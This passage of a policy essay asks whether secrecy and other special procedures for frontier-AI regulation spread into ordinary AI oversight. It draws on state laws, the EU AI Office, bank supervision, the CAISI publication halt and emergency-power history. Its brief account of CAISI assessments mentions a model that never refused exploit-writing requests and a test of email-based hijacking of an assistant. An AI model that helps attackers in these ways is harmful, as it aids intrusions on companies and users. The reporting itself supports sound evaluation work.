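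The New York drafters also seem to have copied a cross-reference from California's law without updating it. California's records exemption covers internal-use risk reports made under its transparency section, which also contains the duty to send them. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but its exemption still refers to the transparency section. This error is better evidence of copying than similar wording, because drafters working independently would be unlikely to make it.

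An Illinois bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, borrowed the title of California's law and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. The copying was partly deliberate. A critic of Illinois's SB 315, quoted in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, complained that the bill broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year.

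The critic's objection concerns a new Illinois requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see everything relevant, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can ban note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted report, and even the state agency gets only a redacted copy, on request. The list of secret records grew from three kinds to five mainly because the audit creates new records, so the growth shouldn't be counted as a loss of openness.

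The same problem makes it hard to say how far these laws depart from the normal standard. An agency will refuse a journalist who asks for an incident report, whereas under ordinary public-records law it would usually have to consider whether that particular report needed protection. But before these laws, developers did not have to write incident reports for the state. The laws do not change court procedure. In New York and Illinois, for example, the attorney general must sue to collect a penalty for breaking the safety rules. These laws contain only one of the three kinds of special procedure, relaxed transparency, and they combine it with new duties to publish.

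The secrecy in SB 53 was meant to satisfy the bill's opponents as well as to guard against danger. An earlier version would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models used internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the change to confidential summaries among the amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This concession could spread by the changed-attitudes route if the industry asked for it again in a bill about hiring or lending and pointed to the three states that had already agreed to it.

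California's constitution provides one safeguard against casual copying by requiring the legislature to state what interest it is protecting when it limits public access to records. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) had to meet that requirement, and a drafter who copied its records exemption into a hiring bill would need to write down a new reason.

The secrecy in these laws might extend to less powerful models in one way. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents involving models below the compute threshold, and the Illinois exemption covers "any report of a critical safety incident", which could include these voluntary reports. Even then, the secrecy would apply only to reports of serious incidents. Both laws also define such incidents by reference to frontier models, so it isn't clear how a court would interpret the exemption.

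### What ordinary AI laws contain

Colorado is a good test of whether ordinary AI laws copy special procedures for catastrophic-risk AI, because it passed a broad law on everyday uses of AI in 2024 and rewrote it in May 2026, after California had enacted SB 53. If people drafting laws on hiring and lending wanted the secrecy rules used for frontier AI, they could easily have included them in the new version.

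The 2024 law did have a similar clause, which let the attorney general demand documents from developers and exempted those documents from Colorado's open-records law. The clause appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which delayed the law and changed the clause's starting date but kept the exemption unchanged. Colorado had therefore written an open-records exemption into an ordinary AI law more than a year before SB 53. Anyone comparing the two laws without checking the dates could easily mistake Colorado's clause for a case of spread.

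The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains neither the exemption nor any system of confidential reports to the state. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public services. If an employer in Denver rejects an applicant in February 2027 partly because of a low score from a résumé tool, the employer must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used. The applicant can also correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

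Companies may withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the applicant when they do. The attorney general must set the detailed rules after giving public notice, taking written comments and holding at least one hearing. This is close to the normal standard described for the résumé firm, and well above what the developer of a covered frontier model gets in Washington.

One clause does resemble a security exception. It exempts a company from explaining anything if doing so would compromise legally required programs for cybersecurity, sanctions compliance, or preventing fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank that turns down a customer could rely on this clause, and unlike the trade-secret clause, it does not require the bank to disclose that it withheld something. But these programs come from financial-crime and security law, and the clause does not refer to frontier models or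 catastrophic risk. If the clause was copied, it more likely came from banking law than from rules for catastrophic-risk AI.

The missing records exemption is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because a state that collects fewer documents has less need for a rule that keeps them secret. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law dropped many of the old one's procedural duties, including impact assessments.

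The EU could not have copied its confidentiality rules for high-risk systems from an older frontier law, because it adopted them together with those for the most powerful models in the 2024 AI Act. Under Article 49, providers will have to list most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, in a public database, but systems for policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public cannot see. This secrecy depends on who uses the system, not on how powerful the underlying model is.

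Drafters of the frontier laws have copied from one another, but neither Colorado's new law nor the EU's high-risk rules show any sign of copying from those laws. These two cases cannot rule out copying elsewhere. Researchers could look for it by searching new bills on hiring, credit or medical AI for a distinctive phrase in all three frontier laws, which require a developer to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction. Finding that phrase in a hiring bill would be strong evidence that it came from the frontier laws.

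### Delay and pre-emption

Rules for everyday AI have changed a great deal since 2024, but mostly because governments have postponed, weakened or blocked them. Colorado's 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June. After Elon Musk's company xAI sued, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The attorney general said he would not enforce the old law while its replacement was pending. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays that too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules.

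Pre-emption happens when a higher level of government stops a lower one from making its own rules. California and Illinois both bar their cities from regulating frontier models. The Trump administration has tried to pre-empt state AI laws, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) says an executive order challenging those laws complicated matters in Colorado.

Delaying a rule is different from spreading a special procedure, though either may leave a rejected applicant without an explanation. When a special procedure spreads, a rule exists but the applicant cannot see how officials apply it, so the remedy is to remove a secrecy clause or restore an appeal. When a legislature delays a rule, officials have nothing to apply, and fixing that requires a new law or an earlier starting date. Goodwin attributes Colorado's change to worries about overregulation, which is nearly the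 opposite of treating hiring software as if it were exceptionally dangerous.

Pre-emption could still lead special procedures to spread. If Congress cancelled the states' hiring rules and gave the subject to a federal agency whose procedures were written for frontier models, the applicant in Denver would lose her right to an explanation, and the agency might refuse to tell her why the tool had passed its tests. She would lose just as much if Congress cancelled the state rules and put nothing in their place, but no special procedure would have spread.

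## Agencies that oversee both dangerous and ordinary cases

A federal agency built for frontier models could leave the applicant in Denver without an explanation even if Congress put no secrecy clause in the hiring rules. Agencies learn their work from the cases they handle. If they start with the most dangerous ones, their staff may apply the same forms, manuals and habits to everything else without any change in the law.

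### How habits travel inside an agency

Suppose one agency tests frontier models for hacking ability and also checks résumé tools for bias. To save money, it trains one group of examiners to do both, so an examiner who spent last year testing a frontier model in a secure room is assigned to a résumé tool this year. She uses the report template from her earlier work, which tells the developer whether it passed and puts the details in a restricted annex.

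She could drop the annex for the résumé tool, but she has little reason to. Her superiors will ask who approved it if she releases something she should have held back, but probably nobody will notice if she holds back something harmless.

The firm could object, since no law lets the agency hide the results of a bias test. But objecting would take months and annoy an examiner who will be back next year. So the firm guesses what went wrong, retrains the tool and submits it again. No court rules on the practice, and the next firm's lawyers tell it that this is how the agency works.

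Special procedures would spread to ordinary cases in this example even though everyone acts reasonably. The spread would not appear in statutes or regulations, so a researcher would need the agency's manuals and letters, or interviews with examiners and firms. The interviews would be hard to interpret, because firms that depend on the agency's goodwill may keep quiet and firms lobbying for lighter rules may exaggerate.

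### Trickle-down in American bank supervision

American bankers have complained for more than a decade that rules for large banks spread to small ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set stricter standards for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The best known is the stress test, a calculation of whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Small banks were exempt, but many said that their examiners expected stress tests from them anyway.

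In *A tiered approach to regulation and supervision of community banks*, Tarullo (2014), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, called this concern "supervisory trickle down". He meant that examiners in practice hold community banks to expectations, or even legal requirements, that regulators wrote for larger banks. The roughly 5,700 community banks at the time made up 98% of insured commercial banks but held just under 20% of the assets. Tarullo did not think they posed a significant systemic risk, so if examiners did hold them to big-bank standards, they did so without the danger that those standards were meant to address.

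Banks had to run stress tests once they reached $10 billion in assets. Tarullo said an examiner could sensibly ask a growing bank with $9 billion whether it had begun to think about the requirement, but had no reason to make a bank with $5 billion start building the capability. Such questions can easily extend the requirement to banks below the threshold, because a bank can hear an examiner's question about its plans as an instruction.

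### How good the banking evidence is

Most of the evidence is testimony. *Too Small to Succeed* (Kaufman, 2017), a skeptical review by a law student, cites Government Accountability Office interviews with representatives of community banks and credit unions. The representatives said that even where a rule exempted them, their regulators might hold them to the standards for larger institutions as a "best practice". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises most community banks, answered that its examiners do not turn best practices into requirements. Neither side is neutral, because the bankers wanted lighter rules and the FDIC was defending its own staff.

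Surveys show that bankers felt burdened, but they give less evidence about the cause. In a 2014 survey, 73% of community bankers said that new rules on checking whether a borrower could repay were holding back mortgage lending. Those rules applied to small banks by law, with some exemptions, so the complaint wasn't about requirements trickling down from large banks. A 2015 survey that asked about actual decisions also found a smaller effect. Of the bankers who answered, 30% said the repayment rule had not affected any of their loan denials, and another 32% said it had affected fewer than a tenth of them.

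Measured costs would be better evidence, but Kaufman found that researchers had collected very little data on them. The clearest figures are for debit cards. Dodd-Frank capped the fee that a large bank receives when a customer pays by card. The average fee at large banks fell from 44 cents to 22 cents, while at community banks, which were exempt, it fell from 45 cents to 43 and stayed there. Critics had predicted that competition would force small banks down to the cap too. This is good evidence against trickle-down through the market, but it doesn't test trickle-down through examiners, who were not involved.

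Kaufman concludes that Dodd-Frank did not put small banks at a significant disadvantage, noting that they had been struggling since the 1980s, but he concedes that some trickle-down may be unavoidable. That seems about right. Regulators took the complaint seriously enough to retrain examiners, so examiners probably did apply some big-bank expectations to small banks, but nobody has measured how often this happened or what it cost.

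### How the Federal Reserve tried to keep the tiers apart

Tarullo worried that supervisors could "inadvertently undo" exemptions that Congress and the agencies had deliberately created. The Federal Reserve's main defense was to run separate supervisory programs for four groups: community banks, regional banks, large banks, and a small set of the most important firms. *Tailoring community bank regulation and supervision* (Tarullo, 2015) describes the oversight of community banks as "an entirely separate undertaking" rather than a diluted version of large-bank supervision.

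The separation affected daily work at the Federal Reserve, which coordinated supervision of the largest firms from Washington while examiners at its 12 regional Reserve Banks handled community banks according to local conditions. These examiners did more of their work off-site, for example by reviewing electronic loan files, so that bank employees spent less time answering questions. All three federal banking agencies also told bankers publicly, and told examiners during training, that the big-bank stress tests did not apply to community banks "either explicitly or implicitly".

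These measures address most of the steps in the résumé example. Separate programs use separate templates. A small bank can show a public statement to an examiner who asks for too much, and the examiner can cite it if someone later asks why she was lenient. But some bankers complained that, under local control, different Reserve Banks treated them differently.

Supervisors could not fix everything, because some parts of Dodd-Frank covered every bank. One was the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. Tarullo thought the rule did little good at community banks and asked Congress to exempt them.

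### The 2018 threshold and the changes since 2025

Dodd-Frank originally applied its enhanced standards to bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tailoring Bank Regulations*. In 2018, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep some of the standards for companies above $100 billion. The 2018 law also exempted most banks under $10 billion from the Volcker rule and raised the threshold for the stress tests that banks run themselves from $10 billion to $250 billion.

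Raising the threshold for enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets mainly helped regional banks. A bank with $5 billion was already legally exempt before 2018, so the higher threshold could not by itself stop an examiner from applying the standards informally. The higher threshold for stress tests probably helped small banks more, because a bank with $9 billion no longer had to prepare for a test it could face after a year of strong growth.

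Looser tiers also carry a risk. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold, when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the weaker standards after 2018 and a change in supervisory culture that made examiners slower to act. The examiners' habits had apparently changed along with the law, but this time toward leniency.

Regulators addressed those habits again in 2025. Rocha (2025) reports in *Community Bank Exams Are About To Change* that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, decided to stop applying examination requirements to community banks from 1 January 2026 unless the requirements were based in law or regulation. It also raised the asset limit for a community bank from $10 billion to $30 billion, and told examiners to stop automatically requiring a full yearly check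 of the models these banks use. The OCC and FDIC proposed to reserve "matters requiring attention", a type of formal criticism, for material financial risks.

The OCC's decision confirms that examiners had been enforcing requirements that no law imposed, but it doesn't prove that those requirements came from big banks. Two of the requirements it dropped concerned fair lending and flood insurance, which have little to do with systemic risk. Critics think the changes go too far. Todd Phillips, a former FDIC lawyer, argued that finding flaws is an examiner's whole job, and Rocha cites a paper that found that supervisors foresee most bank failures.

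In a survey by state bank supervisors, bankers ranked regulation first among external risks in 2024 and sixth in 2025, before the OCC's changes took effect. Such surveys evidently reflect what bankers expect from Washington as well as how examiners behave.

### What carries over to AI

Most of this dispute concerns how much work small banks must do. A stress test is expensive, but it doesn't hide anything from the bank or take away its right to appeal, so it isn't a special procedure in the sense used here. American examiners also keep their findings confidential for banks of every size, so there was no extra secrecy around large banks that could spread to small ones. The banking record is therefore no evidence that secrecy spreads this way.

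Special procedures for catastrophic-risk AI can spread by the same route. An examiner can apply a habit of withholding results to the wrong case as easily as a habit of asking for stress tests, and for much the same reasons. Informal expectations also weaken appeals in practice, because a bank can challenge a published rule it disagrees with but has no decision to take to court when it follows a "best practice" to please an examiner.

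Anyone can look up a bank's assets and see which tier it belongs to, which also gives banking supervisors an advantage that AI regulators often lack. The NSA's threshold, for example, is classified.

### The instruction to CAISI

The closest AI example so far involves CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing center. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI in early June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Trump had signed the order about a week earlier. Hindustan Times also ran the article, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and gave no reason for the halt.

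A short pause in publishing CAISI's scores would have been easy to defend. The NSA and its partners were still setting the threshold for covered frontier models, and published scores for those models might have let outsiders work out roughly where the threshold was.

According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. They also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The trouble had started before the order, in April, when the White House forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Some officials attributed his removal to the White House's feud with Anthropic. In May, the White House had CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

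CAISI continued testing models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to it. The center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June export-control order but had little influence on the decision. Because it cannot give orders, publishing its findings was one of the few ways it could influence others.

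Hickok called the halt "clear evidence" that the order's approach to secrecy would repeat itself. Budd (2026), a North Carolina senator from the president's own Republican Party, also objected. On 26 June, he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role in testing, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

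### What CAISI has published since

The halt did not last for Chinese models, if it ever covered them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a share value from 17 July, so it must have come out later. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable model with freely downloadable weights at the time of the model's release. CAISI put its hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2 never refused when asked to develop working software exploits in ten tests.

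On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

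These assessments make it hard to explain the halt by danger alone. The GLM-5.2 document includes scores for American models on an exploit-writing test, with some of their safeguards turned off. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI published these scores in July, while the agencies were still working on the classified benchmark. It also told would-be attackers which free model would help them without refusing. That disclosure is defensible because defenders need the warning and attackers can try the model themselves, but the same reasoning would justify publishing many assessments of American models.

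Both assessments show American models well ahead. Officials may have been more willing to allow publication when the results were flattering, but two documents are too few to establish that. The two earlier assessments that Budd cited were also about DeepSeek, so CAISI may instead have returned to its usual subject.

By autumn the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The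 claim about publishing is overstated for the summer but may be accurate for assessments since then. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

### Does the CAISI halt count as spread?

The halt departs from normal practice because CAISI, a civilian office, used to publish its assessments and had to stop. The departure would be larger if the law had required CAISI to publish. The halt also extends the order's effects beyond the agencies responsible for its classified process. The link to the order is unusually clear because officials reportedly tied the halt to carrying it out, even if rivalry between offices also played a part.

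This case does not meet, or at least has not been shown to meet, the condition that the danger is missing. CAISI mostly tests very capable general-purpose models, the same kind the order was about. Secrecy spread from one agency to another, but there is no sign that it spread to hiring tools or medical software. Hickok is right that the secrecy reached further than the order's text, but that doesn't show that it reached ordinary AI.

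Some of CAISI's work concerns ordinary risks. Its GLM-5.2 assessment includes mathematics scores and a test of whether a malicious email could hijack the model while it worked in someone's inbox. A business choosing an office assistant would want the results of that test, and publishing a score would give attackers little help. If officials withheld such results for a model with no dangerous capabilities because of the June instruction, a special procedure would have spread to an ordinary case.

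The halt also began differently from trickle-down. The worry in banking was that examiners would extend a standard on their own initiative, against instructions from the top. CAISI's staff had apparently been content to publish until they were told from above to stop. They could still carry habits from security work into ordinary cases later, if the center works mainly with security agencies and then takes on everyday AI.

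### The EU AI Office's wider remit

The European Union's AI Office now oversees both dangerous models and some everyday systems. It supervises general-purpose models, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, gave it new powers over AI systems. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

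A model is the trained program, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The original AI Act of 2024 already gave the AI Office a role when the same company made both. The Omnibus makes the office the only supervisor in such cases, with some exceptions. It also extends the office's role to cases where companies in the same corporate group made the model and the system, and to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

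| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A model developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model | AI Office |
| A sister company of the developer sells the tool | AI Office |
| A small firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model | National regulator |
| An unrelated employer uses the developer's hiring tool | National regulator for the employer, AI Office for the developer |
| A very large social network adds a chatbot | AI Office |
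| A developer's own model runs inside a medical device | National regulator |

The exceptions also include critical infrastructure, the courts, and many systems that the police, border agencies or banks provide, but not hiring tools. So the résumé firm would stay under its national regulator if it built on another company's model, while a competitor owned by a large AI developer would answer to the office that supervises the most dangerous models.

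When overseeing these systems, the AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises, seal records and order a company to give it access to a system. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Omnibus gives the office the powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority under the product safety law of 2019, and adds details that closely resemble the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Most of the office's powers over these systems don't come from the rules on general-purpose models.

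### Whether any special procedure came with the powers

The résumé firm would have nearly the same safeguards as it would under a national regulator, including the Article 18 rights to a hearing and to reasons for a decision. As with general-purpose models, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it, and the Court of Justice can change a fine. The office must publish its final decision with the company's name and any penalty. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can request the documents they need, which matters for a hiring tool.

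A company can see the AI Office's file only on negotiated terms, and it has no right to confidential information, internal documents or letters between the office and national authorities. If a national regulator misread the data and wrote to the AI Office that a hiring tool marks women down, the company might never see the letter. It would still see the accusation in the preliminary findings and could answer it there.

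The other limit concerns inspections. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot ask whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision was legal. Both limits have precedents in EU law outside AI. Competition law has divided review between national courts and the Court of Justice in the same way since 2003, and the limits on access to the file closely follow the Digital Services Act.

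The AI Office's new role does not count as spread because it does not meet the first condition, departure. The role clearly extends the office's oversight to systems that pose no catastrophic danger, such as hiring tools, but the companies keep their normal rights, as do the developers of the most powerful models.

However, the Omnibus does create conditions in which procedures for catastrophic-risk AI could spread into ordinary regulation. The same office will read confidential risk reports from frontier developers and check hiring tools from some of the same companies, and the articles that set out its new role do not require separate teams. Staff who are used to heavily redacted reports might accept the same redactions from a hiring tool's provider, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover both kinds of document. The "adequate resources" that the Omnibus promises the office would help,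 because an understaffed office has more reason to use one template for everything.

It is too early to look for such habits in the regulation of hiring tools, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. After that, outsiders will be able to compare the AI Office's published decisions on these tools with those of national regulators. If the AI Office regularly gave less detail about the same kind of fault, its work on dangerous models would be one likely explanation.

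## Temporary measures that become permanent

Governments usually introduce emergency measures in public and promise to end them, but sometimes the measures stay in force. A power that officials wanted for a few months then becomes part of normal law and applies to people who pose none of the original danger.

A special procedure can spread into ordinary regulation by outlasting the danger it was meant for, even if officials never apply it to a new subject. Suppose a government classifies its tests of a model in 2026 because few other systems are as good at attacking computer networks. By 2029, anyone can download a more capable model. If the tests are still classified, the secrecy now covers a model that no longer poses the danger that justified it.

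### Gross on emergency and normality

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) is one of the fullest accounts of how emergency measures outlast emergencies. Lawyers tend to treat an emergency as a short break from normal life, with special rules that end when it does. Gross, a law professor, thinks this belief is mistaken, and dangerous because people object less to harsh measures they expect to be brief or to affect only someone else.

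The right to silence is his most detailed example. In 1988 the British government let courts in Northern Ireland hold a suspect's silence against him. Ministers said terrorists were training people to say nothing under questioning. But the rule covered every suspect there, and the government passed it as ordinary criminal law even though Northern Ireland already had emergency legislation. In 1994 Parliament adopted almost the same wording for England and Wales. The Home Secretary cited the Northern Irish rule as his example and again talked about terrorists. Many opponents of the 1994 bill had not objected in 1988, and they struggled to explain why they now opposed a rule they had accepted for Northern Ireland.

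Officials also get used to convenient powers. Israel's government gained the power to issue emergency regulations in 1948, and for 25 years used it rarely and mostly for security. After the 1973 war it began to use the power almost routinely in labor disputes and monetary matters. One scholar cited by Gross found that the government often ordered strikers back to work when nothing was especially urgent, because an order was easier than negotiating.

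Critics of emergency powers can also come to accept them. In 1945 Britain imposed emergency regulations on Palestine that Jewish lawyers there condemned as a grave danger to freedom. Israel kept them after independence. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. Begin's government later reformed the regulations in part but argued that a state under siege could not give up special measures.

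Gross adds that each crisis changes the starting point for the next. Officials begin with the powers they had last time and ask for stronger ones, which makes the older powers look mild. Court rulings from a crisis remain as precedents, and agencies created during it stay open. He therefore proposes keeping emergency powers out of the law. In an extreme case, officials would break the law openly, and the public would decide afterwards whether to approve or punish them. The proposal depends on officials admitting that they broke the law.

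These examples show that emergency rules can enter ordinary law, but not how often they do. Gross picked cases where it happened and doesn't count the measures that governments dropped.

### The ratchet and its critics

Some writers make the stronger claim that government power grows during a crisis and only partly recedes afterward. They call this the ratchet. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* argues that "temporary" emergency measures have contributed to the long-term growth of American government in this way. For example, if the executive's power stands at 10 before a crisis, rises to 16 during it and falls back only to 13, the next crisis starts from 13.

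*Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) disputes the idea that temporary emergency measures become permanent. It argues that the theory lacks a mechanism that would let power rise but stop it from falling, since a legislature that can pass an emergency law can also repeal it. Posner and Vermeule also find it implausible that people would keep agreeing to such measures if they always outlasted the crisis, because people ought to learn from the last time.

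Posner and Vermeule suggest that long-run changes in technology and population, rather than emergencies, explain the growth of executive power. A country with airliners and a national banking system might need a stronger executive even if it had never had an emergency. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook opposing trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

Their last objection is that a ratchet might not be bad, because the old level of power could have been too low. They point out in a later article that airline security before September 2001 was based on the assumption that hijackers did not want to die and could not fly the plane. The rules never went back to what they were, and few people would call that a failure.

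Gross's examples supply some of the missing mechanisms, such as officials' habits and precedents. Political incentives might also make powers easier to expand than to reduce. A minister who gives up a power just before an attack will be blamed for the attack, while the harm from keeping the power falls mostly on a few people whom voters rarely hear about. This makes repeal less attractive than doing nothing, though still possible.

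Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, agrees that the evidence for the ratchet is weak. He thinks emergencies matter because they remove opposition to policies officials already wanted. Fear helps officials win support for them, so they have a reason to exaggerate the threat. On this view, an old proposal that suddenly passes during an emergency would be evidence of the effect.

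Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accept that crises make new policies possible but reply that many of those policies were good. They credit the Civil War with emancipation and the Great Depression with social security. These are fair examples of lasting change, but they are weak support for special procedures. Social security gave people a benefit most of them wanted to keep, while a rule that lets officials withhold their reasons takes away some of the information people would need to decide whether to keep the rule.

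### What evidence could settle

To test whether emergency powers last, a researcher could list every power that a country adopted in a crisis and check which were still in force ten years later. But persistence alone would not prove a ratchet effect, because legislatures seldom repeal ordinary laws either. The researcher would also need to compare the emergency powers with similar powers that the same legislature passed outside a crisis.

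The timing of growth in executive power could also help separate the ratchet from long-term trends. Technology would be a better explanation than emergencies if executive power grew steadily between crises, but the case for the ratchet would look stronger if it jumped in each crisis and then stayed flat. Tushnet's account predicts that officials had drafted or requested many of the new powers before the crisis, and archives can show whether they had.

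Counting cannot settle whether the new level is worse, because that depends on how much liberty or openness people would give up for safety. But evidence about whether a power works can narrow the disagreement. If it doesn't work, there is no safety benefit to justify the loss of liberty or openness.

### France after November 2015

Terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. The law let prefects, who represent the central government locally, order house searches without a judge's approval. It also let the interior minister confine people to their homes. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years.

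Police carried out more than 4,000 of these searches. The government also used the powers on people with no connection to terrorism. Before the Paris climate conference that December, the interior minister put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest, arguing that the police could not deal with violent protests while guarding against attacks. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, allowed the house arrests. The 1955 law did not require any link between a person's behavior and the danger that had led to the emergency.

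Those house arrests meet all four conditions for spread. They departed from normal procedure, the minister applied them to new people, those people posed no terrorist danger, and he could not have ordered the arrests without the emergency.

President Emmanuel Macron's government let the emergency end on 1 November 2017, after Parliament had written milder versions of several powers into ordinary law.

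| | State of emergency | Law of October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| House searches | The prefect orders them at any hour, without a judge | A judge must approve first, and night searches need special permission |
| Limits on movement | Up to 12 hours a day at home and up to three visits a day to the police | The person must stay within an area at least as large as a municipality and report once a day at most, for no more than 12 months in total |
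| Who is covered | Anyone who seems to threaten security and public order | People who seem to pose a very serious threat and have links to terrorism |
| End date | A few weeks or months after each extension | At first the end of 2020; none since July 2021 |

The law also kept the powers to set up security zones around events at risk and to close places of worship, now for preaching that encourages terrorism.

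France's 2017 law restored many of the protections lost during the state of emergency. Ministers could no longer use the powers against climate activists, and a judge reviewed each search request before the police acted on it. But the law still gave officials more power over people who had not been convicted of a crime than they had before November 2015, as if France had gone from 10 to 16 and back to about 13 in the ratchet example.

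Reviewers disagreed about the law. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, visited France in 2018 and warned that it amounted to a partial state of emergency in ordinary law. She had earlier written a book on emergency powers with Gross, so her view was not surprising. French senators who reviewed the law in 2020 found the powers useful and recommended keeping them. Officials had come to use the powers more sparingly, with a few hundred searches in more than three years.

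The French Parliament had set the new powers to expire at the end of 2020. It extended them by seven months because of the pandemic, then made them permanent on 30 July 2021, a day before they would have lapsed. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, struck down a provision that would have let officials restrict some released prisoners for up to two years.

The danger had arguably not passed by then, since attacks had continued throughout the period and an Islamist had murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in October 2020. The 2017 law is therefore good evidence that emergency powers last, but weaker evidence that they last after the danger has ended.

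### How sunset clauses have worked

The standard remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause shifts the burden of winning a majority from those who want to repeal a power to those who want to keep it. This helps because repeal is politically less attractive than doing nothing.

The best-known sunset clause is in the USA Patriot Act of 2001. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) uses it to argue that a crisis can also strengthen the people who want to limit the executive. The White House needed a bill quickly, so House Republicans could insist on an end date for many of the most controversial powers, over the vehement objections of the president's negotiators. They also cut back the White House's request for power to detain foreigners indefinitely without court review. In 2005, the British Parliament rejected the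 government's proposal to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge.

In 2003 Gross doubted that the Patriot Act's end dates would make much difference, and he was largely right about the first renewal. The powers were due to lapse on 31 December 2005. Vermeule reports that Congress extended them several times while it bargained, made slight changes and then made most of them permanent. It set two to expire in 2009. The delayed-notice search warrants had never had an end date, so Congress did not have to vote on them.

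One of the two powers given a new expiry date, which let investigators demand business records, did face a contested renewal. Congress kept extending it until 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When it came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then ended the bulk collection. Congress let the power lapse again in March 2020. The text of the clause was the same in 2015 as in the routine renewals, but by then the public knew how the power was being used.

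Canada is the clearest case of a sunset clause that worked. Its 2001 anti-terrorism law let police arrest people to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions during an investigation. These powers would expire in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament voted to keep them. The governing party had no majority, police had hardly used the powers, and the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against keeping them. Parliament restored the powers in 2013, but it had to pass a new bill to do so, and that bill also set an end date.

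Britain renewed its temporary terrorism law more routinely. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. It renewed or rewrote the law for a quarter of a century, with "Temporary" still in the title, and replaced it with a permanent act in 2000.

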